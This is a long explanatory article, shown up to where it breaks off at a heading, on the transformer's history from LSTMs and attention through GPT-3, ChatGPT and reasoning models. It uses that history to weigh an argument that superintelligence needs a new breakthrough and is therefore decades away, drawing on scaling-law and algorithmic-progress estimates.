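# How long the transformer took to mature, and what that implies for the timing of superintelligence

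## What does the argument claim?

The transformer is a neural network design that eight researchers working at Google published in 2017. Today's large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use it. People now cite its history in a dispute about when superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at nearly all cognitive work, will arrive. Some argue that superintelligence is a long way off, because it needs another invention as important as the transformer and such inventions take a decade or more to find and mature. Many researchers inside AI laboratories expect it much sooner. A third group agrees that an invention is missing but still expects superintelligence soon.

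### Networks, architectures and recipes

A neural network is a program that turns numbers into other numbers by passing them through many simple units. The strengths of the connections between units are the network's parameters. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the publication Transformer, compares parameters to knobs, of which a large model has hundreds of billions. During training, a program gives the network an example, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. For an LLM, the examples are passages of text, and the task is to predict the next word or piece of a word. After training, the parameters stay fixed.

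A network's architecture specifies how many layers of units it has, which layers feed into which, and what operation each layer performs. One architecture can come in many sizes. *Why I think strong general AI is coming soon*, an older essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats OpenAI's successive language models GPT-1, GPT-2 and GPT-3 as effectively the same architecture at increasing scale.

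Before 2017 the leading design for language was the LSTM (long short-term memory), a type of recurrent network. A recurrent network reads a text one word at a time and keeps a running summary as a list of numbers. Each new summary depends on the current word and the previous summary, so a computer cannot start on word ten until it has finished word nine. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, pointed out that this prevents the computer from splitting one text among many processors working at once. Recurrent networks also have trouble relating distant words, because information about an early word has to survive every later update of the summary.

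Attention lets a network connect distant words directly. In the sentence "The vase that my aunt brought back from Lisbon fell, and it broke," a network has to connect "it" with "vase", ten words earlier. In an LSTM, information about "vase" passes through ten updates to get there. With attention, the network compares "it" with each earlier word and computes a score for how much that word matters. Suppose only three words count, with invented scores of 4 for "vase", 2 for "Lisbon" and 1 for "fell". A standard function, the softmax, turns these scores into weights of about 84, 11 and 4 percent. The network then mixes the information from the three words in those proportions, so its new representation of "it" comes mostly from "vase".

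Vaswani and colleagues write the whole operation in one line:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The network turns each word into three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. Multiplying the query of "it" by the key of each word gives the scores. Dividing by √d, where d is the length of a key, keeps the scores from growing so large that learning stalls. The values V contain the information that goes into the mix. The network learns how to produce all three lists during training, so no programmer has to write a rule about pronouns. The formula handles all positions in a text at once, so many processors can share the work during training. In the half of the original transformer that generates text, each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions.

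Earlier translation systems had already added attention to recurrent networks. In 2017, Vaswani and colleagues removed the recurrence and used attention alone to pass information between positions. The breakthrough at the time was in translation. Their larger model set a new single-model record for translating English into French after three and a half days of training on eight processors, a small fraction of the computation used to train the best earlier systems.

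The same paper gives an example of a training recipe, which is everything about how people train a model other than its architecture. For English to German, the recipe consisted of about 4.5 million sentence pairs, a rule for adjusting the parameters (an optimiser called Adam), a learning rate that rose for 4,000 steps and then fell, and a few tricks to stop the network from memorising its examples. Newer recipes add reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and gets rewards for success. Researchers can replace any part of the recipe without changing the architecture.

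"Paradigm" is a looser word for a general approach to building AI, and writers disagree about what it covers. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander lists the transformer as a landmark discovery alongside training on human feedback and having a model write out its reasoning before it answers. The last two changed how people train and run models but did not replace the transformer. Someone who says that AI needs "a new paradigm" may therefore be asking for a smaller change than a new architecture.

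### The premises

Set out in full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Superintelligence needs a further breakthrough as large as the transformer.
2. Nobody has found that breakthrough, and finding it will take years.
3. Once somebody finds it, it will take a decade or more to mature.

Therefore superintelligence is at least a decade or two away.

The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts all three premises, with those numbers in them, has to accept the conclusion. But each premise contains a word that can mean more than one thing.

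Premise 1 uses the word "needs", which is a stronger claim than saying that a better architecture could exist and be well worth finding. Transformer makes this point about the start-ups now working on alternatives, saying that LLMs may reach human-level ability before any of the alternatives is ready. The premise also doesn't specify what sort of breakthrough is missing. Some of the sceptics in that article blame the structure of LLMs, while others blame the way laboratories train them. The second group could keep the transformer and change how it is trained.

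The word "found" matters in premise 2 because the missing idea may already be in a paper that few people have read or that looks like a modest advance in a narrow field. "Attention Is All You Need", a paper on machine translation, looked like that in 2017. We can observe only that nobody has recognised the breakthrough yet, which doesn't show that it does not exist.

The word "mature" causes the most difficulty, because the premise has no definite meaning until someone specifies the level of ability a technology must reach. For this argument, that level has to be superintelligence. But the transformer's history only shows how long it took to get from publication to some lesser achievement, such as a popular chatbot or the best models of 2026. Applying that time to superintelligence changes the target, so the resulting estimate could be too short or too long. Superintelligence is a higher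 target and might take longer, while a new architecture would start with computers, software and money that nobody had in 2017.

### AGI and superintelligence

People similarly confuse superintelligence with AGI (artificial general intelligence), an AI that matches humans across nearly all cognitive work. Much of the public debate is about AGI, and the two may arrive years apart.

How far apart AGI and superintelligence are depends on how each is defined. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, puts AGI at roughly the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. It defines superintelligence as at least a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and that needs perhaps a tenth of the time. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI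 development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicts superintelligence by 2030, by which he means AIs at least as good as the best human experts in every field. A system that only just meets Patel's definition would fall between AGI and superintelligence as the report defines them.

If AGI needs a breakthrough, superintelligence needs it too, so sceptics who think AGI needs one also support premise 1. A forecast of AGI in 2030, however, implies only that superintelligence will come no earlier than 2030. It could follow soon after AGI or much later.

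### Three kinds of lag

The argument needs two spans of time, and people often bring in a third.

Search time runs from today until somebody finds the needed breakthrough and publishes or builds it. Maturation time runs from the first publication of the breakthrough until systems built on it reach the stated level of ability. Diffusion time runs from a working technology to its wide use in the economy. The date that the argument is about depends on the first two:

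arrival = today + search time + maturation time

Diffusion comes after the technology exists. Genewein and colleagues mention the possibility that AGI will be a "normal technology", with effects no larger than those of the internet or the smartphone and slow enough for societies to adapt. Someone could believe this and still expect AGI to exist within a few years. Slow adoption by hospitals or banks is no evidence for the argument's conclusion, though it may be an excellent reason to expect the world to look much the same for a while after AGI arrives. The five years that Alexander counts from the transformer to ChatGPT also include more than technical development, because they end at a commercial success, which required both a working model and a company to turn it into a product people wanted.

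Round numbers show how much depends on each premise. The figures below are illustrations, with 2026 as the starting year.

| Assumption | Search time | Maturation time still to run | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| The argument as stated | 5 years | 10 years | 2041 |
| The breakthrough came out in 2024, unnoticed | 0 years | 8 years | 2034 |
| Maturation takes two years | 5 years | 2 years | 2033 |
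| The breakthrough came out this year and matures in two | 0 years | 2 years | 2028 |

If premise 1 is false, the sum no longer applies. The arrival date then depends on how much longer existing methods need, which could be any length of time. Four more years would give 2030, and thirty would give 2056. The falsity of premise 1 would therefore remove this reason for expecting a long wait, but it wouldn't prove that the wait is short.

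The table treats each span as a single known number, but nobody knows any of them, which weakens the "at least" in the conclusion. Suppose someone sees a one-in-three chance that the search takes two years or less and, independently, a one-in-three chance that maturation takes three years or less. The chance of both is one in nine, so this person must allow at least an 11 percent chance of superintelligence within five years, even if their best guess for the whole process is fifteen. Doubt about premise 1 works in the same way. Someone who is 70 percent sure of it must still work out what happens in the other 30 percent of cases, where the transformer's successor is irrelevant.

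A defender of "at least a decade" must therefore show that a short search combined with a short maturation is very unlikely, or that maturation alone almost never takes less than ten years. Showing that ten years is typical would not be enough.

### Who holds which part

The argument in its full form is largely a composite. Its parts come from different people, some of whom would reject the whole.

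Premise 1 has well-known supporters. Yann LeCun said, while he was Meta's chief AI scientist, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs." Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, says the age of scaling has given way to a new age of research, according to the publication Transformer. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long argued that scaling alone will not produce AGI and that the field needs new architectures.

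Marcus also claims OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as an unexpected ally. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Marcus quotes him as betting that there is another architecture to find, as big a gain over transformers as transformers were over LSTMs. The headline goes further than the quotation, in which Altman does not say that AGI is impossible without such an architecture and gives no date.

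Andrej Karpathy, a machine-learning researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Tesla, predicted a long wait. He said in October 2025 that AGI was a decade away, as Marcus reported in *the last few months have been devastating*. Karpathy forecast only the total time, so the decade could be split between search and maturation in several ways.

No prominent author seems to have made premise 3, the claim that a new architecture would need a decade or more after its discovery. The closest claim in online debate is weaker: that a new paradigm is extremely unlikely to get from first idea to working AGI within seven years. It is based on an intuition about how fast AI research usually moves. Alexander, an opponent of the argument, describes the popular version this way: LLMs can never be AGI, a new paradigm is necessary, and therefore AGI is too distant to worry about. That version goes straight from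 premise 1 to the conclusion without saying how long a new paradigm would take.

Writers who reject premise 1 outright are also easy to find. *Why I think strong general AI is coming soon* says that we may not need any other breakthroughs. Patel disputes the time spans instead, because he expects AI systems to take over AI research and make many years of progress in one.

Others agree that something is missing but argue that finding it need not take long. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, thinks AGI may need "one or two more big breakthroughs" but still expects it around 2030, give or take a year, according to *A serious paper about the path to superintelligence*. *But aren’t there big obstacles to reaching superintelligence?*, from If Anyone Builds It, says obstacles may remain but expects researchers to overcome them, partly because far more people are working on the problem than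 in 2012. Alexander accepts for the sake of argument that a new paradigm is needed, but says it could come within a few years.

People in this last group accept only premise 1, so they can reject the conclusion without contradicting themselves. They dispute the number of years in the other two premises. Those numbers need their own evidence, even if LeCun or Marcus is right about the limits of LLMs.

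## How long did the transformer take to mature?

The transformer took anywhere from three to seventy years to mature, depending on which events count as the start and the end. The dates are mostly undisputed, and run from a memory problem in the recurrent networks of the 1990s to the AI systems of 2026. From one date to the next, the change was in the architecture, the size of the model, the training recipe or the product.

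### Before the transformer

Training a recurrent network involves sending an error signal backwards through the text, one step at a time, to work out how much each earlier word contributed to a later error. In an ordinary recurrent network the signal usually shrinks along the way. If 90 percent of it survives each step, about 0.003 percent is left after a hundred steps, so the network learns almost nothing about how a word that far back affects later text.

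*Long Short-Term Memory* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) introduced an architecture to deal with this. The LSTM has units through which the error flows back at constant strength, and gates that learn when to allow access to them. It could connect events more than 1,000 steps apart. The experiments used artificial data, though, and seventeen years passed before an LSTM system came close to the best conventional systems at translating English into French.

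The neural translation systems of 2014 had two networks. One converted the English sentence into a single list of numbers, and the other generated the French sentence from that list. The list was always the same length, so a fifty-word sentence had to fit into the same space as a five-word one. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) removed this bottleneck, though both networks were still recurrent. The first network now produced a separate list for every English word, and the second used attention to make a new mix of these lists for each French word.

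BLEU scores run from 0 to 100 and measure how closely a translation matches human ones. In the comparison with training sentences of up to 50 words, attention raised the score from 17.82 to 26.75, and longer training raised it to 28.45. Moses, a conventional system that translated phrase by phrase, scored 33.30 using 418 million words of extra text. Attention beat Moses, by 36.15 to 35.63, only when sentences with rare words the networks didn't know were excluded. A year later, in *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation*, Luong, Pham and Manning (2015) tried simpler ways of computing attention. Their systems scored 5 BLEU points higher than systems without attention and set a record for English to German.

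In June 2017 Vaswani and colleagues introduced the transformer, a translation model without recurrent networks. Their larger version scored 28.4 on English-to-German translation, two points above the best combination of earlier models. A smaller version also beat every earlier system on that task after twelve hours of training on eight processors, but on English to French it scored below all the older systems in the comparison. On parsing, which means working out the grammatical structure of a sentence, the transformer scored 92.7, against 93.3 for the best existing parser. The team planned to try it next on images, audio, video and longer inputs.

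### New recipes and larger models

OpenAI released its first GPT in June 2018, using a nearly unchanged transformer but a different training method. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues describe first training the network to predict the next word in more than 7,000 unpublished books (pre-training), then training it further on labelled examples of one particular task, such as choosing the right ending for a story (fine-tuning). The model beat the best earlier results on 9 of 12 tasks, often against networks designed for that task alone. The idea was older than the transformer, and other teams had already pre-trained and fine-tuned LSTMs in a similar way.

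Google's BERT followed a few months later. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (*BERT*, 2018) trained it by picking out 15 percent of the words in a text, hiding most of them, and having the network recover the originals from the words on both sides. GPT could use only earlier words. The smaller of the two BERT models was the same size as GPT and had a nearly identical architecture, apart from which words each position could draw on. It averaged 79.6 on a set of language tests, compared with 75.1 for GPT. The new training task doesn't explain the entire difference, because BERT was also trained on English Wikipedia in addition to a collection of books. Still, almost all of the gain came from changes to the training recipe, made a little over a year after the transformer paper.

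GPT-2, which OpenAI released in February 2019, was mainly a larger version of the first GPT. It had 1.5 billion parameters, about fifteen times as many, and OpenAI tested it on tasks without fine-tuning. The results were often poor. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reports that GPT-2 got 4 percent right on one set of factual questions.

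By the time that paper appeared, OpenAI had measured what more scale would bring. In January 2020 Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, reported on models with anything from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters. They measured each model's loss, a number that falls as the model gets better at predicting the next word. When training text was plentiful, the loss L depended on the number of parameters N in a simple way, with N₀ as a constant:

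L(N) = (N₀ / N)^0.076

Each doubling of the parameter count N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, so halving the loss would take roughly 9,000 times as many parameters. The shape of the network hardly mattered. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3 percent of the loss of a model with 48 narrower ones.

GPT-3 followed in May 2020 with 175 billion parameters. Brown and colleagues describe their method as a "relatively straightforward scaling up" of GPT-2's. Instead of fine-tuning the model, they put a few worked examples before each question. On TriviaQA, a quiz dataset, GPT-3 got 64.3 percent right with no examples and 71.2 percent with several, which was better than comparable fine-tuned models. It still did badly at judging whether one sentence follows from another. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a report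 on a GPT-3 workshop, records that participants found it remarkable to get such abilities merely from more parameters and data.

The scaling advice that Kaplan and colleagues gave in 2020 contained a mistake that took two years to correct. They concluded that a laboratory with ten times the computation should make its model about 5.4 times as large but train it on only 1.9 times as much text. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) connects this advice with the building of very large models such as GPT-3, which was trained on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), fewer than two per parameter.

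In March 2022 a team at DeepMind published a different rule in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. After training more than 400 models, they concluded that model size and training data should grow at the same rate. With ten times the computation, a developer should therefore train a model about 3.2 times as large on about 3.2 times as much text. To test the rule, the team built Chinchilla, which used the same computation as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher but had a quarter of the parameters and four times the data. Chinchilla beat both Gopher and GPT-3 on a wide range of tests. It was still a transformer, and the improvement came from dividing the same computation differently between model size and data.

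### ChatGPT and after

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, more than two years after outside developers began using GPT-3. OpenAI had trained a newer model from the same family on human ratings of its answers, so that it would respond helpfully to requests instead of just continuing a text. It then put the model on a free web page. The human ratings changed how the model was trained, but most of what the public noticed was a new product.

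The next large change to the recipe came in 2024. Researchers had found in 2022 that language models solve more mathematical problems when they write out intermediate steps. Just adding "Let's think step by step" before the answer helped, as the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains. OpenAI made this part of training with o1, which it previewed in September 2024. It used reinforcement learning to reward chains of reasoning that ended in correct answers. Other laboratories soon released their own reasoning models.

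The frontier systems of 2026 build on these developments. Laboratories pre-train a large network on text and other data, adjust it with human or automated feedback, and then train it with reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. The systems search the web, write and run programs, and can work on one task for hours. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the full designs of their leading models, so outsiders know the design details mainly from models whose developers release the parameters.

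### Where the clock starts and stops

The table shows the number of years from each of five possible starts to each of four possible ends. In the rows for 1956, 1986 and 1997, the figures are differences between calendar years. In the other two rows, they are measured from the month of publication and rounded.

| Start | To the transformer paper (June 2017) | To GPT-3 (May 2020) | To ChatGPT (November 2022) | To today (October 2026) |
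|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI becomes a named field (1956) | 61 | 64 | 66 | 70 |
| Backpropagation becomes widely known (1986) | 31 | 34 | 36 | 40 |
| LSTM (1997) | 20 | 23 | 25 | 29 |
| Attention for translation (September 2014) | 3 | 6 | 8 | 12 |
| Transformer paper (June 2017) | 0 | 3 | 5 | 9 |

Backpropagation is still the standard method for working out how each parameter contributed to an error. It is a reasonable starting point for someone who thinks neural networks as a whole were the breakthrough and the transformer was one refinement among many.

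People pick very different rows. One online exchange began with an argument that AGI needs a component for assessing thoughts, and that inventing it might be as hard as inventing the transformer, which generates them. A commenter asked what year to count the transformer's development from. Counting from 1956 gives 61 years, the commenter observed, so the missing component would take another 61. The commenter didn't believe this, but also rejected starting in 2019, when AI first somewhat resembled AGI. Another participant argued that the transformer arrived more or less as soon as computers were fast enough to make it useful, so a well-funded search for the next component shouldn't be very hard. A further reply was that years are the wrong unit when spending on AI is growing so fast.

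The figure of 61 years measures how long the transformer took to find, not how long it took to mature, because it runs from the founding of a field to the publication of one idea. It is an odd measure even of the search, since for most of those decades nobody was looking for a better way to process language with neural networks, and no computer could have trained a network of useful size. The claim that the transformer came as soon as computers allowed is also about the search, and other people think it could have come about two years earlier. Even if the claim is true, a new architecture could still take ten years to develop after it appears.

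The rows for 2014 and 2017 are the relevant ones for maturation. The times in those rows still range from three to twelve years, mostly because of the choice of end point. GPT-3 is a sensible end point for someone who wants to know when transformers first did many language tasks without separate training for each. ChatGPT marks when the public took notice.

The transformer has been around for nine years without reaching superintelligence, on either of the definitions given earlier. If transformers ever reach it, they will have taken more than nine years. Nine years of work by a rapidly growing industry were not enough, which gives a defender of the third premise some reason to doubt that two or three years would be enough for a successor.

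How much we can infer from this depends on what took up the nine years. Much of that time went into work that might not have to be repeated for a successor architecture, such as learning how to divide computation between model size and data, or how to train a model to reason before it answers. Researchers have transferred a training recipe between architectures before, moving pre-training followed by fine-tuning from LSTMs to the transformer within a year of the transformer's publication. It is uncertain whether the later recipes would transfer as easily, because nobody knows what the next architecture will look like.

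### One leap or several?

Whether the transformer's start date is 2014 or 2017 depends on what counts as the breakthrough. In another online debate, one participant used the transformer as an example of technology advancing in jumps. The participant argued that no series of small, useful changes led from the carriage to the aeroplane, or from fully connected networks, the simplest kind of neural network, to transformers. Others replied that this comparison left out all the steps in between.

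Vaswani and colleagues acknowledge that they borrowed much of the transformer's design. Attention came from work on translation in 2014. They scored words by multiplying queries and keys, a method already in common use, and added only the division by √d. Other researchers had used self-attention, in which a network compares the words of a single text with one another, for reading comprehension and summarisation. A 2016 model co-developed by Jakob Uszkoreit had used attention without a recurrent network. Uszkoreit then proposed doing the same for translation and started the project that led to the transformer.

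The parts around the attention were not new either. The transformer uses skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output and make deep networks easier to train. Researchers had developed them for image recognition. Google's 2016 LSTM translation system also used them, with eight layers to read the sentence and eight to write the translation, according to *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019). Some earlier networks also processed all the words of a sentence at once, but they used convolution, which combines neighbouring words, so they needed several layers to connect distant ones.

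The remaining work in 2017 was to build a complete translation system without recurrence and make it work very well. Noam Shazeer contributed several details, including running many attention operations, called heads, side by side. Each head can learn to detect a different pattern. The team's tests suggest that individual details like this mattered only moderately. With one head instead of eight, the score fell by 0.9 BLEU points. Replacing the formula for word positions with learned values made almost no difference. None of the tests put recurrence back in, so they don't show how much of the gain came from removing it.

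Performance over time also looks fairly smooth. Participants in the debate pointed out that a chart of the best language-model loss by year shows no obvious jump in 2017, though progress may have become somewhat faster afterwards. Researchers at Baidu reported in December 2017 that the error of LSTM language models also fell along a regular curve as data grew, so predictable scaling was not unique to the transformer. One participant thought a better example of a jump was when neural networks began replacing hand-designed translation systems in 2014.

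The original participant replied that smooth progress in performance doesn't imply that designs change smoothly. Cars overtook horses gradually, even though the car was a new design and not an improved horse. The participant guessed that performance often stays smooth because a new kind of technology usually starts out much worse than the old one, and people tinker with prototypes until it is at least slightly better and becomes commercially viable. The switch then looks gradual on a chart of performance, even though the new design didn't develop from the old one.

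The transformer doesn't fit that description well. It built on the best translation systems of the previous three years, which already used attention, and the people who built it worked at the company that ran one of those systems. Its design was a bold recombination of parts that specialists already knew. It was still a large step in practice, because removing recurrence let researchers train on far more processors at once, and later models, from GPT-1 onwards, relied on that.

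If the breakthrough was the 2017 paper, maturation to ChatGPT took five years. If it was attention, maturation took eight years, but the search for the breakthrough ended three years sooner, so the total is the same. The choice can still affect forecasts. If the next architecture is also a recombination, its main parts may already be published, and part of its maturation may be over before anyone announces a breakthrough.

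### Is a 2026 model still a transformer?

The transformer itself kept changing after 2017. One early change concerned normalisation, a step that rescales the numbers in a layer so that they stay in a manageable range. The 2017 design normalised after adding a layer's result to its input:

output = Norm(x + Layer(x))

GPT-2 moved the step to the entrance of the layer, as *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners GPT 2* (2025), a set of university slides, shows:

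output = x + Layer(Norm(x))

In the newer version, the input x passes along the shortcut without rescaling. The error signal can travel back the same way, which makes very deep stacks of layers easier to train. Most later language models use this arrangement.

Attention by itself treats a text as an unordered collection of words, so the transformer needed a separate way to represent word order. Vaswani and colleagues added sine and cosine values to the numbers for each word, giving every position a distinct pattern. Radford and colleagues trained the first GPT to learn these patterns instead. Many newer models use rotary position encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle that grows with the word's position. The score for two words then depends on the distance between them rather than on their absolute positions.

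Attention takes far more computation on long texts because every token attends to every other. A text of 1,000 tokens needs about a million comparisons in each attention operation, and a text of 100,000 tokens needs about ten billion. In 2017, *Attention Is All You Need* already suggested letting each token attend only to nearby ones. GPT-3 did this in some of its layers, and *Dive into Deep Learning* describes GPT-3's architecture as otherwise the same as GPT-2's. Other designs let several attention heads share keys and values, which reduces the memory a model needs while generating text.

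Mixture of experts changed a different part of the transformer, the small ordinary network that each layer applies to every word after attention. A mixture-of-experts layer contains many such networks, called experts, and a learned router that picks one or a few of them for each word. The model can then have far more parameters without doing more arithmetic per word. According to *Timeline of transformers*, the largest version of Google's Switch Transformer had 1.6 trillion parameters, about nine times as many as GPT-3. This idea is also older than the transformer. Shazeer and others had used it earlier in 2017 to enlarge an LSTM translation system that the transformer then beat.

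Whether the result is still the same architecture depends on how strictly "architecture" is defined. If a transformer is any network in which each position in a text can draw directly on the others through attention, then a model with all four changes is still a transformer. The changes to normalisation and position encoding keep that mechanism, as does mixture of experts. If an architecture includes the exact operation of every layer, then OpenAI had already changed it by June 2018, when it kept only the half of the 2017 design that generates text.

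Some recent models are harder to classify. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, from 2025, uses full attention in only one of every four layers. The other layers keep a running summary of the text, much as recurrent networks did. Because the attention layers still connect words directly, most people would probably call it a modified transformer. But if laboratories kept replacing attention layers until none remained, they would end up with a different architecture without any single step as large as the introduction of the transformer in 2017.

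The choice of definition affects whether the nine years since 2017 measure how long an architecture takes to mature. On the broad definition, those years cover one architecture that its users kept fixing. On the strict definition, laboratories have moved through several architectures, and the newest reached frontier models within a few years of publication.

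## How much of AI's progress came from the architecture?

The architecture, training recipe and amount of computation all changed together after 2017, so the dates alone don't show how much the transformer contributed. To separate the causes, researchers express every improvement in terms of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) needed to train a model. Kaplan and colleagues estimate this at about six operations per parameter for each token of training text. By that rule, GPT-3 took roughly 3 × 10²³ operations.

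The compute-equivalent gain of a better algorithm is how many times as much training compute it would take to get the same improvement without it. Suppose an LSTM reaches a certain prediction error after 10¹⁹ operations and a transformer reaches it after 10¹⁸. The LSTM needs ten times the compute, so the transformer's gain at that error is ten. At a lower error, the gain could be larger or smaller.

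In theory, efficiency gains multiply, so a change that doubles training efficiency and another that triples it should together give a sixfold gain. Researchers therefore measure each change's share of progress on a logarithmic scale, where a tenfold gain accounts for half of a hundredfold gain because 10 × 10 = 100.

### An estimate from published results

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, worked from the historical record. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 with known size, training data, publication date and error on standard test texts. They then fitted a formula to all of them:

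loss = A / Nₑ^α + B / Dₑ^β

Here Nₑ and Dₑ are the "effective" number of parameters and amount of data. Each is the actual value multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the publication year. So a 2020 model counts as larger than a 2015 model of the same size, and the best-fitting growth rate is the rate of algorithmic progress.

By this method, the compute needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Over 2014 to 2023, that compounds to about a 22,000-fold gain, although no comparison in the data directly shows a gain that large. The compute used grew about a millionfold in the same period, so it contributed more than algorithms did. In a second calculation, which averaged each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added, larger models and more data accounted for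 60 to 95 percent of the improvement. Between a 2016 LSTM and GPT-3, scale accounted for 89 percent of the improvement and algorithms for 11 percent.

Ho and colleagues estimated that, other things being equal, a transformer had about 4.6 percent lower error than the other architectures in the data, which were mostly recurrent networks. They calculated that this improvement was equivalent to using 7.2 times as much compute, with an interval from 3.3 to 45.7. On a logarithmic scale, that is about a fifth of the total algorithmic gain, since five factors of 7.2 multiply to roughly 19,000. It equals nearly two years of progress at the average rate.

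A factor of seven seems small for the architecture behind every leading chatbot. An older comparison by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, which Ho and colleagues quote, gave a gain of 61 for English-to-French translation. But it compared the transformer with a recurrent system from 2014, so it includes three years of other improvements. A larger problem is that the formula that produced 7.2 assumes that changing the architecture lowers the error by the same percentage at every scale. If the transformer's advantage actually grew with compute, much of that growth would be counted as progress over time, because later models were also larger. Ho and colleagues tried versions in which the effect of scale changed over the years, and these fitted almost as well, so the historical data can't settle how much of the progress came from the architecture.

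### Curves with different slopes

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) took a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced its newer parts with older ones one at a time, and trained the resulting models. Moving the normalisation step to the start of each layer, as OpenAI did in GPT-2, improved training efficiency by a factor of 1.87. Rotary position encoding improved it by a factor of 1.44, and newer learning rate schedules by less than 1.05.

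The small gains did not multiply as theory predicts. Going by the separate tests, a transformer with four of its parts in their 2017 form should have needed 3.43 times as much compute as the modern one, but it needed only 1.33 times as much. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in the Model T. Even with generous allowances for changes they didn't test, they could explain a total gain of less than 100-fold, far below 22,000-fold.

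They then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed about 6 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high error and 26 times as much to reach a lower one, so the transformer's advantage grew with scale.

Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that a transformer's loss is proportional to C^−0.050, where C is the training compute, so ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11 percent. The LSTMs they trained for comparison predicted words near the start of a passage as well as the transformers did, but fell behind on later words, where a network has to use information from much further back.

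Gundlach and colleagues fitted a curve to each architecture. Both curves start from a floor of 1.9, an estimate of how unpredictable the text is in itself:

transformer: loss − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^−0.093

LSTM: loss − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^−0.067

Ten times the compute removes about 19 percent of the transformer's remaining error, but only 14 percent of the LSTM's. This small difference compounds with each further tenfold increase. The table applies the two formulas at 10¹⁶ operations, within the range of the experiments, and at 10²², about a thirtieth of the compute used to train GPT-3.

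| Compute for the transformer | Transformer's error above the floor | LSTM's error with the same compute | Compute the LSTM needs to catch up | Transformer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 2.80 | 3.36 | 1.5 × 10¹⁷ | about 15 |
| 10²² | 0.78 | 1.33 | 3.2 × 10²⁵ | about 3,200 |

An improvement is scale-dependent when its gain changes with compute, as it does here. If the two curves are extended to lower compute, they meet near 10¹³ operations. The exact crossing point is unreliable because the fit covers only runs above 10¹⁶ operations, but a small enough test could have shown no advantage for the transformer.

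Gundlach and colleagues calculated that the improvements they studied gave a combined 21,400-fold gain over the LSTM at 2 × 10²³ operations, the compute level they took for 2025 from the trend among notable models. The switch from LSTMs to an early transformer contributed a factor of 846. Chinchilla's rule for dividing compute between model size and data, whose benefit also depends on scale, contributed a factor of nearly 10. The other improvements together contributed a factor of about 2.5.

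These figures seem to contradict Ho and colleagues' 7.2, but much of the difference comes from how the gains are counted. When the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows because someone trained a larger transformer, Ho and colleagues' 2024 method counts the gain as general algorithmic progress in that year, while Gundlach and colleagues attribute it to the architecture. Gundlach and colleagues also state that Ho and colleagues credited the transformer with a gain of 60, but they seem to have confused Ho and colleagues' figure with the translation result.

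### How firm are the numbers?

Both estimates changed in 2026. The first version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimated a total gain of 6,930-fold up to 2023. The revised analysis estimates 3,360-fold and tests how much that total depends on the difference between the two slopes. If the difference is a quarter larger or smaller, and the curves must still match the measured error at 10¹⁶ operations, the total ranges from 485 to 35,860. Without that requirement, it ranges from 17 to more than two million. The architecture and Chinchilla's rule account for most of the gain in all these cases, so the ranking of contributions is much more certain than the total.

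Anson Ho reassessed the 2024 estimate, which he had led, in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter from Epoch AI, which researches AI trends. He kept the central figure of about three times per year, but updated data had widened the interval to between 1.5 and 64. He also took seriously Parker Whitfill's criticism that the 2024 method assumes every laboratory has equally good algorithms at any given time. The laboratories with the most compute may also have the best algorithms, in which case the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower.

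Ho finds scale dependence plausible but calls the extrapolation in the newer work heroic. The LSTM runs stopped below 10¹⁷ operations, and the conclusions extend to 10²³. Scale dependence also doesn't easily explain all recent progress. According to Ho, capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, so existing designs had little new scale to benefit from.

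The comparison could be unfair to either architecture. Few people have studied how to scale LSTMs, and better settings might narrow the gap, as they did for an older optimiser that researchers had long dismissed for training transformers. But Gundlach and colleagues trained on passages of only 128 tokens, whereas Kaplan and colleagues mostly used 1,024. The LSTM was weaker in the later part of a passage, so longer passages would probably favour the transformer more.

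### The share that belongs to data

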